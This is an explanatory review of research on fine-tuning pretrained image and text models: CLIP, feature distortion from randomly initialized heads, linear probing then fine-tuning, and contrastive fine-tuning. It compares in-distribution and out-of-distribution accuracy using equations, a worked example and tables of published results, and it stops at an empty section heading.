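# Does fine-tuning with the pretraining objective protect robustness better than fine-tuning with a new task head?

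## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

Most systems that classify images or text start from a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The loss used in pretraining is called the pretraining objective. For a language model, it is usually the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). For the image model CLIP, it is the error in matching images to captions. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for one task, such as naming the animal in a photograph.

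A network trained to match images with captions has no output labelled "zebra", so people usually add a task head, a new output layer for the task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the combined model as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$. The encoder $g$, with weights $B$, turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers called features. The head $v$ turns the features into a score, and with many classes it becomes a matrix with one column per class. A new head normally starts with random weights, so the model's first predictions are random however good its features are.

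The alternative is to rewrite the task so that the original loss and architecture still apply. For example, a class name can become a caption, and a language model can answer a sentiment question with the word "positive". Does this approach keep more of the model's accuracy on data that differs from the fine-tuning data?

### CLIP and its built-in classifier

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same size, scaled to length one, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vectors $u_i$ and text vectors $w_i$, the loss is

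$$L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot w_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot w_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot w_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{u_k\cdot w_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls as both approach one, which happens when true pairs are similar and the $N^2-N$ false pairs are not. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

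CLIP can also classify images with no further training. Researchers write each class name into a template such as "a photo of a zebra", run the captions through the text encoder, and stack the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix. Multiplying an image's features by this matrix gives one score per class. The matrix is called the zero-shot head, and it is an ordinary linear head except that building it requires no labelled images. With it, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million training images. That matches the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on all of them.

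Contrastive training is similar to ordinary classification. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. The image half of CLIP's loss is also cross-entropy, with the batch's captions as the classes. Radford and colleagues describe each pretraining step as a one-off classification task with 32,768 classes (their batch size) and one example of each. So for CLIP, fine-tuning with the pretraining objective can be very similar to fine-tuning with a new task head.

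### The options, and four meanings of "matching"

| Method | Output layer at the start | Weights that change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, random head | Random numbers | Encoder and head | Cross-entropy |
| Standard fine-tuning, zero-shot head | Text embeddings of the class names | Image encoder and head | Cross-entropy |
| Linear probing | Usually random numbers | Head only | Cross-entropy |
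| LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) | The head that linear probing found | Encoder and head | Cross-entropy |
| Contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP) | None of its own: the text encoder supplies it | Both encoders | CLIP's contrastive loss |
| Language model, new head | Random numbers | Network and head | Cross-entropy over classes |
| Language model, label words | The pretrained word-prediction layer | Network, usually with that layer | Word prediction |

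*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name FLYP and made the main case for contrastive fine-tuning. Its cross-entropy baseline starts from the zero-shot head, following *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). The theory of Kumar and colleagues concerns a randomly initialized head. Papers call both approaches "fine-tuning", but the difference matters a lot here because beating a random head may only show that random heads are a bad starting point.

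Wortsman and colleagues also introduced WiSE-FT, a form of weight averaging that can be applied after most of these methods. It combines the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ into $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

"Matching pretraining" can mean keeping the same loss, but there are three other things it can mean, and experiments often change several at once.

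Fine-tuning with the pretraining objective can mean training the same parameters as in pretraining. CLIP's pretraining updated both encoders, while standard fine-tuning usually leaves out the text encoder and updates only the image encoder. Goyal and colleagues ran separate controls for this difference in which they trained both encoders with cross-entropy.

It can also mean starting fine-tuning from the same function as the pretrained model. A zero-shot head preserves the pretrained model's predictions until the first update, whichever loss is used, but a randomly initialized head does not.

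Contrastive fine-tuning on class names keeps the pretraining loss formula but replaces the web's varied captions with a few hundred stock ones. The batches also differ. Goyal and colleagues used batches of 256 on a wildlife dataset with 182 species, so some species must appear more than once in every batch. When a batch contains two zebra photos, the loss counts each one's "zebra" caption as a wrong answer for the other, which they deliberately left uncorrected.

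### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the test sets

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on new examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on examples from a different one. "Robustness" here means accuracy under natural shift, where the test images are unmodified but differ in who collected them, where or when they were collected, or their style. Unless stated otherwise, it excludes adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to cause an error. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as adversarial attacks, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

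Five of the test sets are variants of ImageNet:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has sketches in place of photographs.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

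Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on the last dataset, while stronger models improve steeply. This pattern comes from how its makers chose the images. All five datasets date from 2020 or before, but *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) still test on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

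Two more datasets come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in actual use. In WILDS-iWildCam, the model identifies the species in a photo from a camera trap, a fixed camera that animals trigger. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports about 130,000 training photos from 243 traps, with 48 unseen traps in the OOD test set. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. In WILDS-FMoW, the model classifies a satellite image as one of 62 building or land-use types. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model performs worst.

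Goyal and colleagues summarise their results with an average over all seven sets, which therefore mixes three different measures. Zero-shot CLIP also starts from a lower level on the two WILDS tasks. Wortsman and colleagues report that it scored below 30% on both, so fine-tuning has a lot of room to improve performance there and less existing ability to damage.

### Effective robustness, and how it fades

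Comparing OOD accuracy alone can mislead, because models that do better ID generally do better OOD as well. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, yet the first has lost far less. Their answer is effective robustness, the OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict:

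$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is a trend fitted to the accuracies of many ordinary models. The trend is nearly linear when each accuracy $a$ is converted to its logit, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. For ImageNetV2, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896.

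Wortsman and colleagues tested a large zero-shot CLIP model that scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. The fit predicts about 64.7% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is nearly 6 points. After standard fine-tuning from the zero-shot head, the model scored 86.2% and 76.8%. The fit predicts 76.9% at that ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness fell to about zero even though both accuracies rose.

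The same fine-tuning also lowered plain accuracy on the other four ImageNet variants. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 77.7% to 65.4%, and the average over all five shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

Andreassen and colleagues had found this fading in image classifiers generally. They scored models at every epoch (one pass through the training data) while fine-tuning on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The effective robustness of pretrained models peaked partway through fine-tuning and was gone on ImageNetV2 by the end, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, some effective robustness survived to the end, and they don't explain the difference.

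The rise in effective robustness before the peak is partly an artefact of the measure. A hypothetical model with no accuracy drop would show a similar peak, because the fitted curve bends away from the diagonal and then returns to it. When Andreassen and colleagues divided effective robustness by the gap between the curve and the diagonal, the peak disappeared but a mostly steady decline remained, so the decline is real.

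For their large models, the team froze the features and trained only the head, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 still disappeared. Radford and colleagues saw much the same in CLIP, where a linear probe raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Feature damage, which Kumar and colleagues use to explain OOD losses in full fine-tuning, cannot account for these cases. Freezing the encoder also doesn't guarantee a good OOD result. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven strategies on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, and found that linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%).

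Andreassen and colleagues also tried to stop effective robustness from fading, and two of their attempts amount to early tests of matching. First, they mixed ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the mixing, but the model retained no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set. Second, they mapped the ten CIFAR-10 classes onto ImageNet's 1,000 and kept the pretrained head, which also failed to help. Because these networks were pretrained to predict class labels, keeping the head preserved roughly the original kind of loss as well as the original starting function. These results count against any simple rule that matching protects robustness, but the evidence is weak because the pretrained-head runs trained only the last layer and the shift was mild.

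Effective robustness also depends on its baseline. The trend line comes from models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) used several ID test sets instead of one and concluded that zero-shot CLIP has no effective robustness gain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that filtering CLIP's pretraining data changed its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but barely changed it on sets of natural photographs. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore come from having seen sketches during pretraining.

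This is less of a problem when two fine-tuning methods start from the same pretrained model and use the same labelled data, since both build on the same pretraining data. In that setting, comparing their ID and OOD accuracy is mostly enough. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) similarly measures the change in OOD accuracy from the pretrained model.

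Tuning is harder to control for. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for ten epochs at two learning rates (the size of each update), one ten times the other. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Goyal and colleagues rightly chose their settings on ID validation data alone, but ID accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between two such learning rates. A gap of a few OOD points between two losses could therefore come from the learning rate chosen for each.

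## How can an untrained head damage pretrained features?

When fine-tuning starts from a random head, most of the early error comes from the head, but gradient descent changes every weight that contributes to the error, including those in the pretrained encoder. Kumar and colleagues call the resulting damage feature distortion. They showed, in a model simple enough for proofs, that the encoder's features change for inputs that resemble the training data and stay the same for inputs that don't, and that afterwards no single head suits both.

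### Why only some features move

The model is $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where the encoder $B$ is a matrix that turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and $v$ is the head. The correct output for every input, ID or OOD, is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, so one encoder and one head could in principle be correct on all inputs. Pretraining has produced an encoder $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, the correct outputs are $Y$, and the loss is the squared error $\|XB^\top v-Y\|^2$.

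Kumar and colleagues consider a setting with roughly 10,000 input dimensions, training examples that cover 5,000 of them, and 100 features. The training data therefore misses many directions in the input space, some of which appear in the OOD data.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

The rightmost factor in the gradient is $X$. If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training example, then $Xu=0$, so gradient updates leave its features $Bu$ at their pretrained values however long training runs. The prediction for $u$ can still change, because the head changes.

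This wouldn't matter much if the head could settle on the right weights by itself. But the head and the encoder move together. When training takes very small steps, the quantity

$$vv^\top - BB^\top$$

stays exactly the same from start to finish. This is a known property of two-layer linear networks, usually called balancedness. It means that a head can't grow from zero to its proper size unless the encoder grows too, and the encoder can only grow in directions that the training data covers.

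### A worked example

An example with two input dimensions and one feature shows the problem. Suppose the pretrained encoder $B$ and the true weights are both $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the features are perfect and the correct head is $v=1$. All the training data lies along the first axis. The correct output is 0.6 for the input $(1,0)$ and 0.8 for the unseen input $(0,1)$.

Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and looks for a $v$ with $0.6v=0.6$. It finds $v=1$ and gets both inputs right.

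Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and the first encoder weight $b_1$, while the second weight stays at 0.8. Balancedness keeps $v^2-b_1^2$ at its starting value of $-0.36$, and training stops when the model fits the data, at $vb_1=0.6$. Together these give $v^4+0.36v^2-0.36=0$, so $v\approx0.67$ and $b_1\approx0.90$. The model now fits the first axis exactly, but on the second it predicts $0.67\times0.8\approx0.53$ instead of 0.8.

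Stopping early doesn't help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.67 and the prediction on the second axis is most accurate at the end of training. The head would have to reach 1 to get that axis right, but then $b_1$ would be $\sqrt{1.36}\approx1.17$ and the model would predict 1.17 on the training axis, where the correct value is 0.6.

The same two equations give the result for any other starting head:

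| Starting head | Final head | Final $b_1$ | Prediction on first axis (truth 0.6) | Prediction on second axis (truth 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 (from linear probing) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 1.55 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0.6 | −0.80 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly, so neither training loss nor ID accuracy can distinguish them. In the last row, the most extreme case, the head starts with the wrong sign, and training flips the feature along the first axis rather than correcting the head.

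### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 puts a floor under the OOD error of fine-tuning in the general case. At every moment of training,

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the OOD data varies in the direction where it varies least. If it were zero, the OOD data might never leave the directions that training covered.
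- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)$ measures how strongly the pretrained features depend on directions outside the training data. $R_0$ is the set of input directions that the features respond to, and $S^\perp$ is the set of directions without training data. In the example the value is 0.8.
- $k$ is the number of features, and $w_\star=B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the vector of true weights.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The minus sign looks odd, since it makes the floor lower when the features are worse. It's there because the pretraining error and the fine-tuning error could happen to cancel, which Kumar and colleagues consider unlikely but couldn't rule out.
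- $\varphi$ is the head alignment error, defined by $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. It compares the starting head $v_0$ with the correct head $v_\star$.

The alignment error matters most here because it is the only term that depends on how the head is initialized. A head of zeros or small random numbers has almost no overlap with $v_\star$, so $\varphi$ is large; in the worked example, it equals 1. If the OOD data varies equally in both directions, the formula taken at face value gives a minimum error of 0.2, and the actual error is 0.27.

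The proof follows the same logic as the example. Fine-tuning never changes the features outside the training directions, so the model can predict well there only if its head is close to $v_\star$. But moving the head that far from a bad start forces a large change in the features inside the training directions, which makes the predictions there inaccurate. The model therefore can't predict well both inside and outside those directions.

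The theorem only gives conditions under which fine-tuning must fail, and a small $\varphi$ doesn't guarantee success. The definition squares the overlap between the heads, so the starting head of −1 in the table has an alignment error of zero but still ends up with exactly the wrong answer.

A related result shows that linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's as the pretrained features approach perfection. Another shows that fine-tuning has lower ID error whenever the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can correct them.

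This argument depends only on the head's initial weights and doesn't involve the pretraining loss. It therefore gives a reason to avoid untrained heads, but not to avoid task heads or cross-entropy in general. Starting from a zero-shot head already avoids much of the problem.

### Linear probing first

If a bad starting head causes the damage, an obvious remedy is LP-FT, which trains the head before updating the encoder. Proposition 3.7 states that if the pretrained features are perfect, LP-FT has zero OOD error throughout training, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some OOD error.

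The proposition is weaker than it sounds because, with perfect features, the probe already fits the training data exactly, so every gradient is zero and the second stage changes nothing. LP-FT does well there because it is identical to linear probing. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on the error in the useful case, where the features are good but need some adjustment. In slides for a talk, they call their analysis of LP-FT "very toy" and list deep non-linear networks and classification among the open questions.

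LP-FT also had a precedent in Li and Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), a method for adding a new task to an image classifier without losing the old one. The method first trains the new output weights to convergence while the rest of the network stays frozen. Li and Hoiem report that this warm-up step greatly helped plain fine-tuning keep its accuracy on the old task.

The warm-up did not remove the damage. Even with it, a network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on bird species fell from 57.0% to 50.9% on ImageNet. Frozen features kept the full 57.0% but reached only 52.5% on the birds, against 57.0% for fine-tuning. These results measure loss of an old task rather than OOD accuracy on the new one, but they show a similar trade-off between preserving pretrained features and fitting the new task.

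In language, Howard and Ruder's *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (ULMFiT, 2018) introduced gradual unfreezing, which trains the top layers first and then adds one lower layer at a time. They wanted to avoid both aggressive fine-tuning, which wipes out what the model learned in pretraining, and overly cautious fine-tuning, which converges slowly and overfits. *FUN with Fisher* (2023) later described gradual unfreezing and LP-FT as versions of one algorithm that differ in which layers they unfreeze and when. LP-FT unfreezes all the encoder layers together.

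Gradual unfreezing doesn't always help. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, found that it slightly lowered performance on all tasks, although it made training somewhat faster. T5 writes its answers as text, so it has no untrained head. If the main benefit of gradual unfreezing is to protect the encoder from an untrained head, T5 had little to gain from it. The T5 experiments did not test that explanation.

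### The experiments on ten shifts

None of these earlier papers used the trick to improve OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues tested it on ten shifts and compared it with linear probing and with fine-tuning from a random head. Four were the ImageNet variants other than ObjectNet. The others were:

- CIFAR-10 to STL, another set of small images with nearly the same classes
- CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1
- Living-17, where a model might learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then see polar bears
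- Entity-30, a similar test with broader categories such as fruit and insects
- DomainNet, with training on sketches and testing on photographs, paintings and clip art
- satellite images from FMoW, split by continent here instead of by date

The team used CLIP encoders for ImageNet and DomainNet, and ResNet-50s pretrained on unlabelled images with MoCo, a contrastive method, for the other datasets. For every dataset except ImageNet, they tried six learning rates for fine-tuning, ran each three times and chose between them using ID validation data. For ImageNet, they tried three learning rates and ran each once.

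| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning, random head | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ID average** | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| **OOD average, all ten shifts** | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

The averages fit the theory well. Fine-tuning is more accurate than probing on ID data but about 7 points less accurate on OOD data, and LP-FT is more accurate than either method on both. Better ID accuracy doesn't fully explain LP-FT's OOD gain over fine-tuning. At checkpoints where LP-FT and fine-tuning both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning 81.8%, so LP-FT had higher effective robustness.

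DomainNet accounts for a large part of the gap. Without it, the OOD averages are 59.7% for fine-tuning, 64.7% for probing and 67.6% for LP-FT. Fine-tuning also did worse than probing on DomainNet's ID data (84.5% against 89.4%), so it did not gain ID accuracy at the expense of OOD accuracy. The reason may be that the training set has only about 20,000 images. In the 2025 comparison on DomainNet, full fine-tuning beat probing, so the order of the two can change with the set-up.

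LP-FT's lead over plain probing is also uneven. The two are within about a point on four of the six test sets in the table, and more than half of the average lead comes from the two CIFAR tests. With CLIP encoders on Living-17, LP-FT scored slightly below probing on OOD data, with 77.0% against 78.6% for a ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% for a larger vision transformer. Fine-tuning from a random head reached 67.3% with the ResNet and 81.5% with the transformer. So the second stage of LP-FT mainly raises ID accuracy while preserving the probe's robustness, and often adds little to that robustness.

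### Do the features really distort?

To check the mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured the straight-line distance each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, the average distance with fine-tuning was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With LP-FT, it was 0.0011 and 0.0009, roughly a twentieth as far. On CIFAR-10, features moved about 30 times less with LP-FT than with fine-tuning. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons, all except fine-tuning on FMoW.

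The drop in movement with LP-FT strongly supports the claim that a random head causes large feature changes. The difference between ID and OOD images is much weaker evidence. In the linear model, features outside the training directions don't move at all, but on Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones. Real photographs of polar bears and black bears have a lot in common, so an update that moves the features of one also moves those of the other. The theory also defines distortion as movement that a single head can't handle, and we can't tell from distance whether that happened.

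The early-stopping test is more direct, because stopping at the right moment should fix the problem if fine-tuning simply overfits. The team used OOD test accuracy to choose each method's settings and fine-tuning's stopping point, which no one could do in practice. Fine-tuning's average accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below probing's 67.1%. Fine-tuning overtook probing only on FMoW, with 40.2% against 37.1%.

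The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large distribution shift, and fine-tuning did better than probing when either condition did not hold. With an older MoCo encoder that was 10 points worse on ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 71% on OOD images from Living-17, and probing scored 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on the two mildest shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, though the margin on ImageNetV2 was small (71.5% against 69.7%).

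### How long to train the head

Ideally, then, the features should move a little. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, treated the length of the probing stage as a way to control how much. For cross-entropy loss, they split each update to an image's features into three factors: a slowly changing term that depends on the encoder, a direction set by the head, and the gap between the correct label and the current prediction. They call the last factor energy, and define its starting value as

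$$E=\mathbb{E}\,\|e_y-p_0\|$$

where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and $p_0$ is the vector of predicted probabilities when fine-tuning begins. With ten classes, an untrained head that gives each class 10% starts with $E\approx0.95$. A head that gives the right class 95% starts at about 0.05. Ren and colleagues show that $E$ times a constant limits how far the features can move on average, although they say the bound is loose.

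In this account, a random head has a second disadvantage because its weights change quickly in the first steps, so the direction factor keeps changing and pulls the features in one direction and then another. Ren and colleagues swapped heads between encoders that had been fine-tuned after different amounts of probing. Encoders that began with well-trained heads were largely interchangeable, while those that began with an untrained or barely trained head did not work with the other heads.

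They then probed for anything from 0 to 200 epochs before fine-tuning, and found that the best length was usually somewhere in between:

| Pretraining and new task | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo), to flower species | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet with labels, to STL | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, to flower species | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |

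With good features the choice hardly matters, as in the second row. In the third row, where the features came from ten classes of tiny images, a long probe lowered the score by 17 points. Ren and colleagues explain such cases by arguing that a long probe leaves too little energy to fix poor features. That doesn't fit this row very well, because the probe got only 7% of the training images right, which left plenty of error to drive changes. Something else about a long-trained head on bad features must be doing harm. All of these tests use ID data, so they measure how much adaptation helps the new task, but not how much it reduces robustness.

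For text models, Tomihari and Sato's *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) supports the original explanation. After training on Amazon reviews, LP-FT models were more accurate than fine-tuned models on three other sentiment datasets, and their features generally changed less. Tomihari and Sato also point to the size of the head's weights, which grows much more during probing than during ordinary fine-tuning. Features generally changed less in the models with these larger heads.

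### Shortcuts

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) asked whether preventing distortion is enough. They studied simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest cue that predicts the label and ignore harder ones.

In the main experiment, each training image is a CIFAR-10 picture joined to a handwritten digit. The picture determines the label, but the digit matches the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, so reading the digit is an easy shortcut. The test images pair STL pictures with random digits, so a model that relied on the digit does badly.

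| Accuracy with random digits (%) | 95% match in training | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Training from scratch | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning abandoned good pretrained features and relied on the digit, a bad cue in the training data, while LP-FT mostly kept those features. The failure in the linear model is different, because features outside the training directions stay intact but the head no longer suits them. A well-trained head protects against both failures, so we can't tell from a good LP-FT result which one it prevented.

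Trivedi and colleagues found some evidence that feature distortion and reliance on easy cues are separate problems. They made the probing stage harder in three ways, for example by perturbing the features so that the head couldn't rely on one easy cue. Accuracy with random digits rose by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. On real datasets, the features changed about as much with the harder probing stages as with ordinary LP-FT, so the small gains there did not come from reducing distortion. The largest of these gains was on CIFAR-10, where the best variant raised average OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0%.

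Ordinary LP-FT did worse on CIFAR-10 for Trivedi and colleagues than for Kumar and colleagues. Both teams started from a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 and tested on STL and CIFAR-10.1. Averaged over the two test sets, fine-tuning scored about 87% in both papers. LP-FT scored 92.1% for Kumar and colleagues but 86.8% for Trivedi and colleagues, slightly below fine-tuning. Trivedi and colleagues' results on Living-17 and DomainNet followed the earlier pattern, but LP-FT needed very small learning rates and frozen normalisation settings to do well, so its second stage did almost no fine-tuning.

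LP-FT also ranked first for accuracy on corrupted images, but not on every safety measure. Fine-tuning ranked higher than LP-FT for robustness to adversarial attacks and for calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) on OOD data. Probing ranked highest for calibration on ID data.

### When the task needs a new feature

The 2022 theory assumes that pretraining has already found all the useful features. Three papers from 2026 drop or change that assumption.

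*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends error bounds for very wide networks to a pretrained network with a random head. Earlier results did not directly cover this combination of trained and random weights.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied how large the new head's starting weights should be. They used diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own weight in each layer, and calculated which solution fine-tuning picks when many would fit the data. The answer depends on a number for each input $d$:

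$$\sqrt{k_d}=2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

Fine-tuning uses input $d$ more readily when $k_d$ is larger. Here $\hat\beta_d$ is the weight pretraining learned for that input, $c$ and $\lambda$ describe the size of the initial weights before pretraining, and $\gamma$ is the size of the new head. Inputs that mattered in pretraining have a larger $\hat\beta_d$, so fine-tuning favours them. But if $\gamma$ is large enough that $\gamma^2$ far exceeds the first term, every input gets nearly the same $k_d$, and pretraining no longer influences the solution. A new head can therefore do damage by being too large as well as by pointing in the wrong direction. The calculation concerns accuracy on the new task, not on shifted data.

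*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) raises a more serious problem for LP-FT. In the paper's model, the correct answer depends on $m+1$ features. Pretraining has found $m$ of them, so fine-tuning has to learn the last one.

Linear probing then gives the wrong head even with unlimited data. The probe can't use the missing feature, so it adjusts the weights on the other $m$ features to compensate. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change back. The encoder changes along with them, as it would with a random head, so LP-FT delays the distortion but doesn't prevent it.

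They simulated this with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. To measure distortion, they fitted a new head to the fine-tuned features and tested it on the original pretraining task. LP-FT ended with about as much distortion as fine-tuning. Its test error was low in the first epochs and then rose.

Two other methods kept the old features nearly intact and learned the new one. The first trains the head much faster than the encoder, so the head stays close to optimal for the current features. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this works with a number of examples proportional to $d$, however many features the model already has. Their proof assumes the limit of an infinitely faster head and a very small starting weight for the unused feature. The second adds a penalty for moving the encoder's weights from their pretrained values. Both took many more epochs than LP-FT.

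Kumar and colleagues tried milder forms of both on Living-17, with less success. A ten times higher learning rate for the head gave 80.4% OOD accuracy and a penalty on moving the encoder gave 80.0%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 82.6% for LP-FT. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. A tenfold higher learning rate is far from an infinite one, and Living-17 hardly needs new features, since a linear probe already classifies 96.5% of its ID images correctly. Boursier and Flammarion's simulation also uses test data from the training distribution, so it shows that LP-FT can lose pretrained features but doesn't measure how much this reduces OOD accuracy.

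## What happens when CLIP is fine-tuned with its own pretraining loss?

LP-FT gives fine-tuning a better head to start from but keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP) uses CLIP's pretraining loss and has no separate head. Goyal and colleagues found that FLYP raised average OOD accuracy by 4.2 points over standard fine-tuning. Their standard fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot head, so the gain can't come from avoiding a random head. But LP-FT reached the same average OOD accuracy as FLYP with cross-entropy, so most of this gain doesn't require the pretraining loss.

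### One training step

FLYP turns a labelled dataset into image-caption pairs and carries on with pretraining. For each batch:

1. Take 512 labelled images for ImageNet, or 256 for any other dataset.
2. For each image, pick a caption template at random and fill in the class name.
3. Compute CLIP's contrastive loss on these pairs.
4. Update both encoders by gradient descent.

Classifying a new image works as it does in zero-shot CLIP, but with the fine-tuned encoders.

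In standard fine-tuning, each class has its own column of weights in the head, so the column for "zebra" can change without affecting the one for "horse". With FLYP, the same text encoder produces both class vectors, so an update from zebra photos can also change the vector for "horse". Related classes start with similar vectors, and the shared encoder may help keep them similar.

Goyal and colleagues contributed a broad comparison of this procedure with the alternatives. They don't present the procedure itself as new, since other teams had already fine-tuned with slight variations of it.

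### The main comparison

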